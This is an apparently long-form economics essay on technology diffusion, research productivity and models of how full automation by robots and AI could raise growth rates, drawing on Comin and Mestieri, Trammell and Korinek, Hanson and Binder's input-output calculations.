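Adoption lags have fallen fastest outside the rich group, so new technologies now reach poor countries not long after they reach rich ones. Some of this decline may be built into the data, because an invention from 1983 is too recent to show a fifty-year lag. But the gap in how intensively countries use new technologies has widened. Outside the rich group, intensity of use falls by about 0.5% relative to rich countries for each year later that a technology was invented.

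This second trend fits the data only loosely. Cars, an old technology, have a much wider gap than personal computers, and the year of invention explains only 11% of the variation outside the rich group. Comin and Mestieri acknowledge that there may have been a single break around 1860 instead of a steady decline, though the steady decline fits better. They also checked whether poor countries use less technology simply because demand for it rises faster than income. Allowing for this reduced the trend only slightly, to 0.44% a year.

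In 1820 average income in the rich group was 1.9 times that of other countries, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times, an increase in the ratio by a factor of 3.9. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a growth model, changes in how late countries adopted technologies and how intensively they used them made the ratio grow by a factor of 2.9, which they count as 75% of the actual increase. Late adoption explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains the divergence in the twentieth.

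These results imply that countries outside the rich group still have a lot of catching up to do. On average, they use these technologies at 47% of the rich group's intensity, so matching that group would roughly double the productivity they get from the technologies. If that doubling took fifty years, it would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth.

They also suggest that easier access to information would deliver only part of this gain. Most countries already have electricity, telephones and cars, and people who know how to use them. Comin and Mestieri list some possible causes of continued low use, including taxes, interest groups that block a technology, bad roads and a lack of credit, but they do not try to establish the actual cause. A technology that cut Mokyr's access costs to nearly zero would help producers find out what the best producers do. It would not improve the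 roads, although it might help a government work out how to pay for improvements.

History therefore supports the exhaustion argument, since Western Europe and Japan slowed sharply as they approached the American level. But most countries have never come close enough for exhaustion to be their main problem. Catch-up can fail to start, as in China before the reforms, or stall while large gains are still available. The best-practice gap can even widen within a rich country, as it has among American factories since 1987.

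### Two percent a year at the frontier

Some of America's early growth was catch-up, although Jones treats its steady growth of about 2% a year as the record of a country at the frontier. On De Long's estimates, American income per person in 1870 was only two thirds of Australia's, then the highest in the world. By 1993 American income per person had risen about ninefold, or 1.8% a year. The highest income per person in any country rose only sixfold, from Australia's level in 1870 to America's in 1993, or about 1.5% a year.

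These figures may understate progress, because price statistics miss many improvements in the quality and variety of goods, such as antibiotics, which a family in 1870 could not buy at any price. De Long notes that correcting for these omissions might raise measured growth over the period by a factor of two or three. A higher average would not by itself show that growth sped up when electricity or computers arrived.

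Both technologies took a long time to affect productivity. Paul David described electricity's slow adoption in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of mechanical power in American factories. They did not provide half until about 1920.

The delay made economic sense. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order the work required, put the factory on one floor and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new building, and owners with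 a working steam-powered factory had little reason to abandon it. Productivity in American manufacturing grew very quickly in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's station opened.

Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. From 1973 to 1995, output per hour in American business grew by about 1.5% a year. Growth then rose to about 3% a year until 2004, as computers became much cheaper and firms reorganised around them, especially in retail and wholesale trade. It fell back to about 1.5% for most of the next fifteen years.

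Nine years of faster growth left output per hour about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been. That is a large gain, but it raised the level of productivity without permanently raising its growth rate. Computers kept improving after 2004, but productivity growth did not stay at 3%.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2025 show no clear sign of a similar surge from AI. They imply that output per unit of labour, with labour adjusted for education, rose by about 1.5%. Output per hour usually grows a little faster because it lacks this adjustment. One year is weak evidence, and someone judging electricity by factory productivity in 1900 would have badly underestimated its effect in the 1920s.

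### More researchers for the same growth

Steady growth at the frontier has required a growing research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measure that increase. They define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, which they calculate as research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers. If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep the economy growing at a fixed rate for ever.

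Since the 1930s, American research effort has risen by a factor of 23 while growth in total factor productivity has slowed. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or more than 5% a year. At this rate, research effort has to double about every thirteen years to keep growth constant.

Bloom and colleagues also looked at individual technologies, because research spread across more products could leave each with less attention even if ideas were no harder to find. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found that research on crop yields and medicine also became less productive.

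The main objection to Bloom and colleagues' measure is that it counts ideas in percentages. If one team raises output per worker from 100 to 102, and a later team of the same size raises it from 200 to 202, both add two units, but the second team counts as half as productive. Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that TFP has tended to rise by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. If so, part of the measured decline arises because each idea has to add more than the last to count as equal to it.

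This makes the decline smaller but does not remove it. If TFP rises by the same amount each year while research effort grows 23-fold, each researcher still adds only a twenty-third as much as before. Constant yearly gains would also slow long-run percentage growth, because the same gain is a smaller and smaller percentage of a growing economy.

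## What changes when machines supply the labour

The East Asian Tigers ran out of people to bring into factories, but an economy with capable enough robots could add labour by building more of them whenever that was profitable.

### How diminishing returns disappear

The example economy in the first section had one unit of labour, taken here as one worker, and the production function K^(1/3) × L^(2/3). It stopped growing at 8 units of capital and an output of 2. At that point an extra unit of capital adds only about 0.08 to yearly output, while 0.05 of that unit wears out each year. The worker earns labour's two-thirds share of income, which is 1.33.

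Suppose a robot can do everything the worker does and costs two units of capital. The robot initially earns 67% of its price a year and equipment earns 8%, so investors buy robots. As the number of robots grows, equipment becomes scarce relative to robots again and its return rises. The two returns are equal when each robot has one unit of equipment. A robot and its equipment together cost three units of capital and produce one unit of output a year.

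| Total capital | Output of one human worker with all capital in equipment | Output of robots and their equipment, without people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 12 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 24 | 2.9 | 8 |
| 48 | 3.6 | 16 |

Giving a single robot more and more equipment would still be wasteful. But investors can now buy another robot along with the equipment, so doubling capital doubles output.

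The example is a simple case of a model by Trammell and Korinek, in which robots become worth building once there is enough capital per worker. With 8 units of equipment per worker, a robot costing up to 16 units would return at least as much as spending the same amount on equipment. Wages rise as an economy gets richer, so increasingly expensive robots become profitable. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines can do all work at any finite cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth building.

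### Growth in an AK economy

Once output is proportional to capital, the growth rate follows in two steps. Let A be yearly output per unit of capital, s the share of output that people reinvest, and d the share of capital that wears out each year. Output is A × K, so:

yearly change in K = s × A × K − d × K

Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital, which is also the growth rate of output:

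growth = sA − d

With the robots above, the economy needs three units of capital for each unit of yearly output, so A is one third. The table assumes 5% of capital wears out each year. It also shows what would happen if each unit of capital produced twice as much.

| Share of output reinvested | Growth with A = 1/3 (doubling time) | Growth with A = 2/3 (doubling time) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7% (42 years) | 8.3% (8.3 years) |
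| 40% | 8.3% (8.3 years) | 21.7% (3.2 years) |
| 60% | 15.0% (4.6 years) | 35.0% (2.0 years) |
| 80% | 21.7% (3.2 years) | 48.3% (1.4 years) |
| 100% | 28.3% (2.4 years) | 61.7% (1.1 years) |

An economy that automated everything but still reinvested only 20% of its output would grow by 1.7% a year, which is slower than the United States grows now. With A at one third, the economy has to reinvest 15% of output to replace capital that wears out, and only reinvestment above that level adds to capital. Raising reinvestment from 20% to 80% of output therefore raises the share that adds to capital from 5% to 65%, so growth increases thirteenfold.

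The formula is essentially Harrod and Domar's, with depreciation added. As they concluded, a higher saving rate again raises growth permanently, because investment can now supply labour as well as machines.

Binder points out that Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, partly because returns on further investment are low. In the example, equipment earned about 3% a year, net of wear, before the robots arrived, and capital earns 28% afterwards. That return would give owners a strong reason to invest, though people who expect to be much richer may spend more now.

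### Why each machine would produce more

Many factories leave their machines idle at night and at weekends because staffing more shifts is expensive. If robots did the work, a machine that now runs for 80 hours a week might run for 160 and produce twice as much. Doing this throughout the economy would raise A from one third to two thirds, as in the right-hand column of the table.

The real gain would be smaller, because oil refineries and power stations already run around the clock. Binder also notes in Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that equipment has to cool and cutting tools have to be replaced. Machines also wear out faster when they run for longer. If wear doubled to 10% a year, growth with 80% reinvested would be 43% instead of 48%. Binder expects a smaller increase in wear, because buildings and pipelines decay at much the same rate however heavily people use them. Part of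 official depreciation also reflects equipment becoming obsolete, which would not happen if technology stood still.

Cheap labour also makes different production methods worthwhile. If the price of a robot fell from two units of capital to one, investors would give each robot only half a unit of equipment, and A would rise from 0.33 to 0.53. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers practical versions of this, such as more labour-intensive processes and cheaper, shorter-lived plants.

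In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) model an economy with no technical progress, where investment builds both AI workers and ordinary capital. In this model, the economy grows by more than 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. At a saving rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000. That is also roughly their estimate of the actual cost, which they base on chip prices and a guess at how much computation the human brain performs.

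The saving rate that gave 1.7% growth in the first example gives about 30% here. The difference comes mostly from A, which has to be about 1.5 in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. Reaching that value requires spreading equipment very thinly. If investors divide their money in the way that makes growth fastest, each AI worker has only about $6,400 of other capital, compared with $424,000 per American worker on the figures Erdil and Besiroglu use. That may be enough for accounting, but it is hard to see how anyone could make steel with it. Their cost estimate also leaves out robot bodies, covering only computing and electricity. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about 50%.

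### From a higher level to a higher rate

A one-off gain in efficiency has very different effects in the two kinds of economy. Suppose better methods raise output by 20% for any given inputs. With one human worker, the example economy's output rises from 2 to about 2.63, then stops growing again. The rise is 31% rather than 20% because part of the extra output goes into more capital.

In the AK economy the same gain raises A from 0.33 to 0.40. With 80% of output reinvested, growth rises from 21.7% to 27.0% a year and stays there. After ten years the economy is about twice as large as it would have been without the gain, and after twenty years about three and a half times as large. A better method makes every machine more productive, including the machines that build the next ones, so the benefit compounds.

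When machines supply the labour, spreading best practice raises the growth rate lastingly. In the earlier example with a fixed frontier, catching up raised productivity by 54% and growth then faded to nothing. In the AK economy with 80% reinvested, the same productivity gain raises growth from about 22% to 36% a year and shortens the doubling time from 3.2 years to 1.9. Mokyr's limit still applies, but to the economy's growth rate instead of its size. Once the gap has closed, growth stays at 36%, and only new knowledge can raise it further.

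### Partial automation

Most economies would spend a long time between these two extremes. Joseph Zeira published a model of the intermediate cases in 1998, which Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) simplify in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Production consists of many tasks, and machines can do a share α of them. This share is also the exponent on capital in the production function. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so for output per worker:

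growth = growth of TFP + α × growth

Rearranging gives growth in output per worker = TFP growth / (1 − α), where α is the share of tasks machines do. If TFP grows by 1% a year, output per worker grows by 1.5% when machines do a third of the tasks, 2% when they do half and 10% when they do 90%. A one-off gain of 20% in TFP eventually raises output by 31% when machines do a third of the tasks and multiplies it about sixfold when they do 90%. The gain still raises only the level of output, not its long-run growth rate, but the economy takes so long to reach the new level that the effect could look like faster growth for decades. When machines do all the tasks, output has no finite level to settle at, and the gain raises the growth rate permanently.

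Under Zeira's model, two centuries of automation should have raised the growth rate and capital's share of income, but both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues' explanation of this stability depends on how easily one input can replace another.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace labour with capital. An elasticity of 2 means that when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms use 2% more capital per worker. The table shows four economies that each start with one unit of capital and one of labour, an output of 1 and a wage of 0.5. Capital then grows while labour and technology stay the same.

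| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 units of capital | Output with 1,000 units | Labour's share of income with 1,000 units | Wage with 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 99.9% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 50% | 16 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 3% | 8 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 501 | 0.1% | 0.5 |

When the elasticity is below one, output in this example cannot exceed 2, however much capital people accumulate. At exactly one, output has no ceiling, but each extra machine adds less than the last. Above one, output per unit of capital eventually stops falling, and growth is again approximately sA − d. Machines can therefore sustain growth on their own without being perfect substitutes for people.

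Trammell and Korinek say the elasticity today is at most one. In data up to 2025, they found little sign of a change, either in overall growth or in the supply chains for robots and computers.

Automation can raise the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, but automating only some tasks may not. A car needs brakes however many wheels it has, but a machine can replace the person who fits them. Suppose that production needs ten tasks in fixed proportions and that one worker divides her time equally among them. If machines take over nine, she can spend all her time on the tenth, and output can rise at most tenfold. If machines take over the tenth as well, that limit disappears, because capital can supply every task even though the tasks still complement each other.

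Aghion and colleagues use this reasoning to explain the steady record. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth settles at about 2% and capital's share of income at about a third, even though machines end up doing nearly every task. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend a limited share of their income on them, while the few tasks left to people stay expensive. This result holds only if automation doesn't get too far ahead of investment. Otherwise, capital's share can rise to 100% and the economy becomes an AK economy.

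Forecasts for the next few years mostly describe partial automation. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examines a modest scenario in which machines take over more cognitive work and add less than half a percentage point to yearly GDP growth by 2030. This forecast is consistent with Korinek's expectation that full automation would transform growth, because the two assume different amounts of automation.

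### Hanson's estimates

The economist Robin Hanson built an early quantitative model of an economy with machine workers. He announced it on an internet mailing list (Hanson 1998) and set it out fully in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In his main example, the world economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years before machines can replace workers. Afterwards it grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. If labour that only people can do keeps a fifth of its former weight in production, the economy doubles every 27 months instead.

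Hanson wanted a conservative estimate, so instead of using an AK model he assumed that doubling all inputs less than doubles output. He also assumed that computer prices halve every two years, which accounts for nearly all of the acceleration. If computer prices stayed constant, his formula would give growth of about 4.3% after the transition. The growth comes from making workers out of computers that keep getting cheaper, so the estimate depends on computer prices continuing to fall.

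Hanson makes the AK argument in a later blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. He writes that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but that workers multiply much more slowly and capital is of little use without them. If factories could also make substitutes for almost all workers, he thinks the economy could plausibly double every month or so. He cites past transitions as support, since the economy's doubling time fell from about 250,000 years among foragers to about 1,000 years with farming and 15 with industry.

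Doubling every month means a continuous growth rate of 830% a year. Even if people reinvested everything, A would have to be about 8.4, 25 times the value in the example, which means the capital stock would have to produce its own value every six weeks. Hanson gives no calculation in the post to support this. A single factory may well make goods worth as much as its equipment in a few weeks, but much of that value is in parts and materials it bought. The steelworks, mines and power stations that supply it also have to double. The historical pattern is weak support too, since it rests on very few transitions.

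Hanson was more cautious about this mechanism in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He wrote that making workers as fast as the economy needs them could easily double or quadruple growth, and he attributed the rest of the speed-up to cheaper computing and faster innovation. He put the world economy's doubling time at about 15 years, so quadrupling growth would cut it to a little under four years, close to the 3.2 years in the example with 80% reinvested.

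### Automating production or automating research

In the latest version of their survey (*Annual Review of Economics*, 2026), Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would greatly raise the growth rate under almost any standard assumptions. Automating research alone might not, because even if inventors had as many assistants as they wanted, people would still have to make the goods, and new ideas might keep getting harder to find.

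In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, which uses estimates by Bloom and colleagues, population growth of 1% a year can sustain TFP growth of about 0.33% a year when people do the research and 0.5% when machines do. With a constant population, exponential growth would not continue in either case.

There could still be a burst of progress first. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers. The stock of these chips has been doubling about every ten months. Automated research could also help automate production sooner, and the faster growth would then last. Research on chips and software has run into diminishing returns more slowly than research in general, so automated research might speed itself up. Trammell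 and Korinek leave open whether enough research could proceed in parallel for that to happen.

### Labour's share of income and wages

In most models of full automation, labour's share of income falls towards zero because the stock of machines keeps growing relative to the number of people. In the example where each robot takes two units of capital to build, a human worker adds as much output as two units of capital. With one worker, wages are 20% of income when there are 8 units of capital and 2% when there are 98.

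Trammell and Korinek describe an exception, which they regard as a special case. In it, machines can build more machines without people, but consumer goods still need labour, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in making them is exactly one. If capital had an exponent of one third in that sector, consumption would grow a third as fast as the machine stock, and labour would keep two thirds of the income from consumer goods. Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray (2021), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-run Share of Labor*, show that labour's share of income will vanish if robots can reproduce themselves, some households are patient enough to keep saving, and spending patterns eventually settle down as people grow richer. If people instead kept moving their spending towards goods that workers still made, workers could keep moving into those jobs.

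Wages can rise even as labour's share falls. In the elasticity table, an elasticity of 2 cuts labour's share from 50% to 3%, but output grows so much that the wage rises sixteenfold. People whose work differs even slightly from that of machines become more valuable as machines become abundant. Trammell and Korinek compare this to immigration, which can raise the total pay of existing workers when the newcomers have different skills, even if some of them lose.

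If robots are perfect substitutes for workers, wages can fall. The worker in the first example earned 1.33 with 8 units of equipment. After the robots arrive she earns 0.67, the same as a robot, because investors have moved most of the equipment money into robots, leaving her one unit of equipment. Cheaper robots would lower her wage further, while general gains in TFP would raise it. In Trammell and Korinek's version of this model, wages rise only if TFP grows faster than capital's exponent times the growth in robots' output per unit of cost. If that exponent is a third and robots improve by 30% a year, TFP has to grow by more than 10% a year. A shortage of land or other natural resources would make wages even less likely to rise.

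Demand for human service could keep some wages high. Hanson suggests that rich people may still want human entertainers and servants, and Korinek suggests childcare, sport and religious services as other examples. Trammell and Korinek point out that total spending on horses has not fallen towards zero since cars arrived, although horses do a far smaller share of the work.

Wages may also matter less to people who own machines. In Hanson's 2001 model, wages eventually fall as fast as computer prices, which halve every two years. But income per person can rise quickly if people keep owning a fixed fraction of the capital. Someone who owned none would have only a shrinking wage, or whatever others chose to share.

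## How fast a fully automated industry could copy itself

The examples so far assumed how much a unit of capital produces in a year. Finding the real figure is harder, because an economy has thousands of kinds of capital that depend on one another. A lathe contains steel, a steelworks needs electricity, and building a power station takes steel and lathes. How fast the capital stock can multiply depends on what each industry needs from the others.

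### Von Neumann's economy and Leontief's tables

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand if it puts its whole surplus back into production. On its fastest path, every industry grows at the same rate, so the proportions between industries stay fixed. That rate is the maximum self-reproduction rate, also called the Von Neumann growth rate.

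In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from every other industry. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the electricity and ore that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. According to Binder, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly industry could prepare for a war with the Soviet Union.

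Two industries are enough to show how the calculation works. One makes machines, including robots, and the other makes materials. Robots do all the work in both.

| To produce $1 a year of | Machines in place | Materials used up each year |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Materials | $1.50 | $0.20 |

Suppose the economy makes $100 of machines a year, which uses up $50 of materials. The materials industry has to produce $62.50, because it uses $12.50 of its own output. The machine makers need $100 of machines in place and the materials producers need $93.75 (1.5 × $62.50), so the whole economy needs $193.75 of machines.

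The economy therefore makes new machines worth 51.6% of its stock each year (100/193.75). If 10% of the stock wears out annually, growth is about 0.42 a year and the economy doubles every 1.7 years. The materials industry has to grow too, so this is much slower than the machine industry alone would suggest. A dollar of machines in that industry makes a dollar of machines a year, which after wear would imply growth of 0.90 a year and a doubling time of about nine months.

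If consumers take half of the new machines, 25.8% of the stock is left for investment each year. Replacing worn machines still takes 10%, so growth falls to about 16% a year and the doubling time rises to 4.4 years.

For any number of industries, the calculation is:

x = Mx + Wx + gCx

x lists each industry's yearly output, and g is the growth rate. For each dollar of an industry's output, M gives the materials it uses up, W the replacements for worn-out capital, and C the capital it needs in place. Only one value of g allows every industry to have a positive output, and a computer can find it for 400 industries as well as for two.

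Prices do not affect the growth rate if each industry makes a single product. If machines doubled in price, a dollar's worth of machines would contain half as many dollars of materials, and making a dollar's worth of materials would require twice as many dollars of machines. The two changes cancel out, so the growth rate is still 0.42.

### The American figures

In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder does this calculation for the United States. He combines official data on each industry's equipment and buildings with the 2017 input-output tables, the latest detailed set, which cover 398 industries. He also adds the roads, water systems and publicly owned power companies that private industry relies on, which raises the total capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

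The result depends on how many hours factories run, and Binder considers four cases. Plants could run as they do now, at full capacity during their existing shifts, around the clock with realistic pauses for maintenance (as in a wartime emergency), or at the theoretical maximum of 168 hours a week. He expects a robot economy to operate between the emergency case and the maximum.

The economy has to build the robots and computers that replace workers. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000 in mass production, although humanoid robots currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands. At $30 an hour, a robot working nearly all the time would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and would pay for itself in six weeks. He also assumes a server with eight AI chips, which costs about $425,000 including its share of the data centre, can do the thinking of some 130 workers. The figure of 130 comes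 from Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate of how much computation the human brain performs.

| Growth rate per year | Plants run as now | Full capacity in existing shifts | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Adding the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Adding costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
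| Adding construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Adding consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

With everything except consumption included, output would grow at 0.59 a year in the emergency case, doubling every 14 months, and at 0.95 a year at the theoretical maximum, doubling every 9 months. The allowance for mining and energy doubles the capital those industries need, to cover poorer ores and a costlier electricity grid.

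Robots and computing make little difference in the table, but this depends on their price. In his article for general readers, Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in their cost would not significantly affect growth. His technical figures show a larger effect. In the emergency case, a tenfold rise cuts growth from 0.79 to 0.46 a year and lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. A rise that large is well within the uncertainty, since Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match the brain spans four orders of magnitude.

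An economy growing at its maximum rate would have a very different mix of output from today's. Construction would rise from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1% and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Making robots would take only 1.4%. Moving from today's mix to this one would take several years. Such an economy would have so few consumer services that its growth would hardly depend on whether machines could replace doctors or babysitters.

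Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using tables with only 45 industries, and gets rates comparable to those for the United States. He sets aside Ireland, where multinationals' accounting inflates output, and Britain, where the capital data look faulty.

### Waiting for the factory to open

A half-built factory produces nothing. At 2% growth a year's delay costs little, but in an economy that doubles every year it costs half of the final output. In the two-industry example, suppose each machine takes half a year to install. The machines that start work today were then made when the economy was smaller, so:

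growth = 0.516 × e^(−growth × delay) − 0.10

A half-year delay lowers growth from 0.42 to 0.34 per year. A two-year delay lowers it to 0.23, and the economy then doubles every three years.

Long delays also reduce the benefit of better machines. If each machine produced twice as much, growth would rise from 0.42 to 0.93 without any delay, but only from 0.23 to 0.38 with a two-year delay, because waiting takes up most of the time.

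For the table above, Binder assumes an average lag of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. The lag is about half the construction time, because builders add materials gradually and the last ones go in shortly before the building is finished. A six-month lag therefore corresponds to a building that takes a year. Most factories take one to two years, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

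Some important facilities take longer to build. New large data centres and chip factories take multiple years, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. If the average lag for all buildings were two years, the growth rate in Binder's emergency case would fall from 0.79 to about 0.48 per year, before any allowance for mining and energy. The economy would still double in about 17 months.

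In the third part of his series, Binder estimates lags industry by industry and separates the time it takes to make something from the time a customer waits for it. A large power transformer can take years to arrive but only about three months to build. The rest of the wait is a queue, which would shrink if manufacturers expanded. He also assumes that AI eliminates the time regulators take and that builders match the fastest construction times ever achieved. Some waiting remains however fast the crews work, because concrete has to harden and a new chip factory needs time to reduce its share of faulty chips.

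With these shorter lags, growth in the emergency case is about 0.68 a year, before accounting for costlier mining and energy. This is close to his result with uniform lags, so the extra detail makes little difference. The assumption about regulation matters more, because permits and inspections can take as long as the building work.

### Saving and consumption

These rates assume that people reinvest everything. To allow for consumption, Binder uses a formula from Frank Ramsey's theory of saving, which describes how a planner would divide output between the present and the future:

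growth = (r − ρ) / η

The maximum self-reproduction rate is r. The discount rate ρ measures how much less people value the future, whether from impatience or because they may not live to enjoy it. The term η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. A high η means people who expect to be rich soon would rather consume more now.

The bottom row of the table is for ρ = 10% a year and η = 1.5. In the emergency case, this gives growth of about 0.32 and a doubling time of 2.2 years. At the theoretical maximum, growth is 0.57 and output doubles in 1.2 years. Estimates of η run from about 1 to 2, which gives doubling times from 1.4 to 2.8 years in the emergency case. A discount rate of 10% is high, though Binder points out that fear of war or catastrophe could justify a high rate.

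Nobody plans a real economy in this way, and competition may push reinvestment up. Suppose two equal countries can each grow at a rate of up to 0.80 a year. One reinvests everything, and the other reinvests enough to grow at half that rate. After two years the first produces about 2.2 times as much as the second. A government worried about its neighbour's army might find that gap hard to accept.

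People may also invest less than is optimal in a model. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* discusses GATE, a model of AI automation which implies that investing about $25 trillion in AI in a single year could be worthwhile. Investment on that scale could make sense because workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year and AI could capture much of that. Actual investment is far lower. One explanation Epoch AI considers is that an individual AI firm can keep only a small part of the benefit it creates.

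### Who would buy it all?

While growth is at its fastest, households would buy hardly any of the output, so growth would not depend on them wanting twice as many cars every year. In the two-industry example without consumption, every new machine goes to a firm that makes machines or materials. Steelworks buy excavators, mines buy steel, and both buy robots.

Factories can make only more factories for a while, but the investment pays off only if they eventually help produce things someone wants, such as houses, hospitals or weapons. A firm buys an excavator because it expects someone to pay for what the excavator helps to produce.

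Output could grow a lot before it satisfied everyone's wants. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, which would take about four to seven years at the growth rates that allow for consumption. Consumption would rise throughout that period. Binder calculates that if an economy reinvested half its output, both the economy and the goods going to people would double every 20 months.

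People who had lost their wages and owned no machines could spend only what others chose to give them, so their needs might add little to demand. But governments competing for military power could still use any amount of steel. Lack of demand therefore seems more likely to limit the number of doublings than to slow the first few.

### Production designed for robots

Today's production methods suit human workers who earn high wages. In the third part of his series, Binder considers how much faster production could grow if firms redesigned it for robots, using only methods that exist or have existed.

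Much of what firms buy is needed only because they employ people. A mine buys lunches, runs a payroll and rents office space, and its trucks have cabs. Binder removes everything that exists only for workers, and cuts 10% from the cost of things such as vehicles and factory buildings that would be simpler without people inside. The largest saving comes from offices. These changes raise growth from about 0.68 to 0.88 a year, counting the shorter lags but not costlier mining. He is more confident in this improvement than in the others.

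Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable. An economy that doubles every year grows about a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine that lasts 30 years is a negligible part of the economy for most of its working life. In the two-industry example, suppose a new design cuts the cost of every machine by 20% but makes it wear out at 15% a year instead of 10%. At an interest rate of 5%, a machine of the old design costs $0.15 a year in interest and wear for each dollar of its price, and its cheaper replacement costs $0.16 (20% of $0.80). A firm today would keep the durable machine. But the cheap design raises the economy's maximum growth from 0.42 to 0.50, because the money saved can buy more machines straight away.

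It is uncertain how far engineers could take this. Foundations must carry their load and power lines their current, however soon they will be replaced. Binder's limits for each type of equipment are estimates by Claude, an AI model, and are not based on measurements. With these limits, shorter-lived equipment by itself raises growth from 0.68 to almost 0.85, and about half of the increase comes from cheaper buildings.

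Firms could also use more labour and less equipment. On Binder's figures, robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage. In his central case, half of all industries would then cut their other equipment per unit of output by more than half. He warns against taking the numbers too seriously, because economists' estimates of how readily firms swap labour for capital are based on small changes in wages, and this change would be very large.

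### What closing the best-practice gap would add

A lasting productivity gain raises the growth rate in an economy that makes its own labour, so spreading best practice could matter more there than in today's economy. Binder starts from Bureau of Labor Statistics data, in which a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces about 1.5 times as much as the average plant from the same inputs.

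Binder assumes that AI could close only about a third of this gap. In 2019, Nicholas Bloom and other economists found that management practices, research, spending on information technology and workers' education together explained about a third of the difference in productivity between plants. AI could plausibly supply all four. The rest reflects pricing, location and errors in the data, which good management cannot change. Closing a third of the gap would raise the average manufacturing plant's productivity by roughly 12%. For other industries, which lack the official figures, Binder assumes a gain of 10%.

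Even this overstates the effect on growth, because some productive plants excel at saving labour, which is worth little when robots are cheap. Binder assumes that half the gain saves labour alone and the other half saves every input equally. Nobody has measured this split across plants, so he relies on studies of how technology has changed over time. Under this assumption, an average plant needs only about 6% less equipment and materials.

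In the two-industry example, cutting all inputs by 6% raises growth by 13%, from 0.42 to 0.47, because the savings reinforce each other. Machines need less material, and producing that material takes fewer machines. If the average plant closed the whole gap and needed a third less of everything, growth would double to about 0.85.

The best-practice gain is modest mainly because Binder counts little of the measured gap as real. He may be too cautious about AI, which might manage plants better than any manager does today. But that improvement would count as new knowledge, and his calculation includes only what the best plants already do.

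With the shorter lags, all four changes together (production without people, shorter-lived equipment, more labour-intensive methods and better practice) give a growth rate of 1.28 a year, or 1.41 with the most optimistic equipment designs. At either rate, the economy would double about every six months. These rates leave out consumption and the rising cost of materials.

### Why the maximum rate has fallen since 1947

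American input-output tables go back to 1947, and Binder calculates the free-labour rate for several years since then. The rate more than halved between 1947 and 2017.

American industry became much more productive per worker over those seventy years, largely by replacing workers with machines. Binder illustrates this with a steel mill that employed fifty people in 1947 and a modern one that employs five but has far more machinery for each ton of steel. The modern mill is better when workers are expensive, but the old one would be better if labour were free, because the same amount of machinery would make more steel and the mill's earnings would cover the cost of replacing it sooner.

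Best practice depends on prices. If a firm with cheap robots copied today's leading steelmaker, it might be copying the wrong methods. Past growth in labour productivity is also a poor guide to how fast an automated economy could grow, because capital productivity fell as labour productivity rose.

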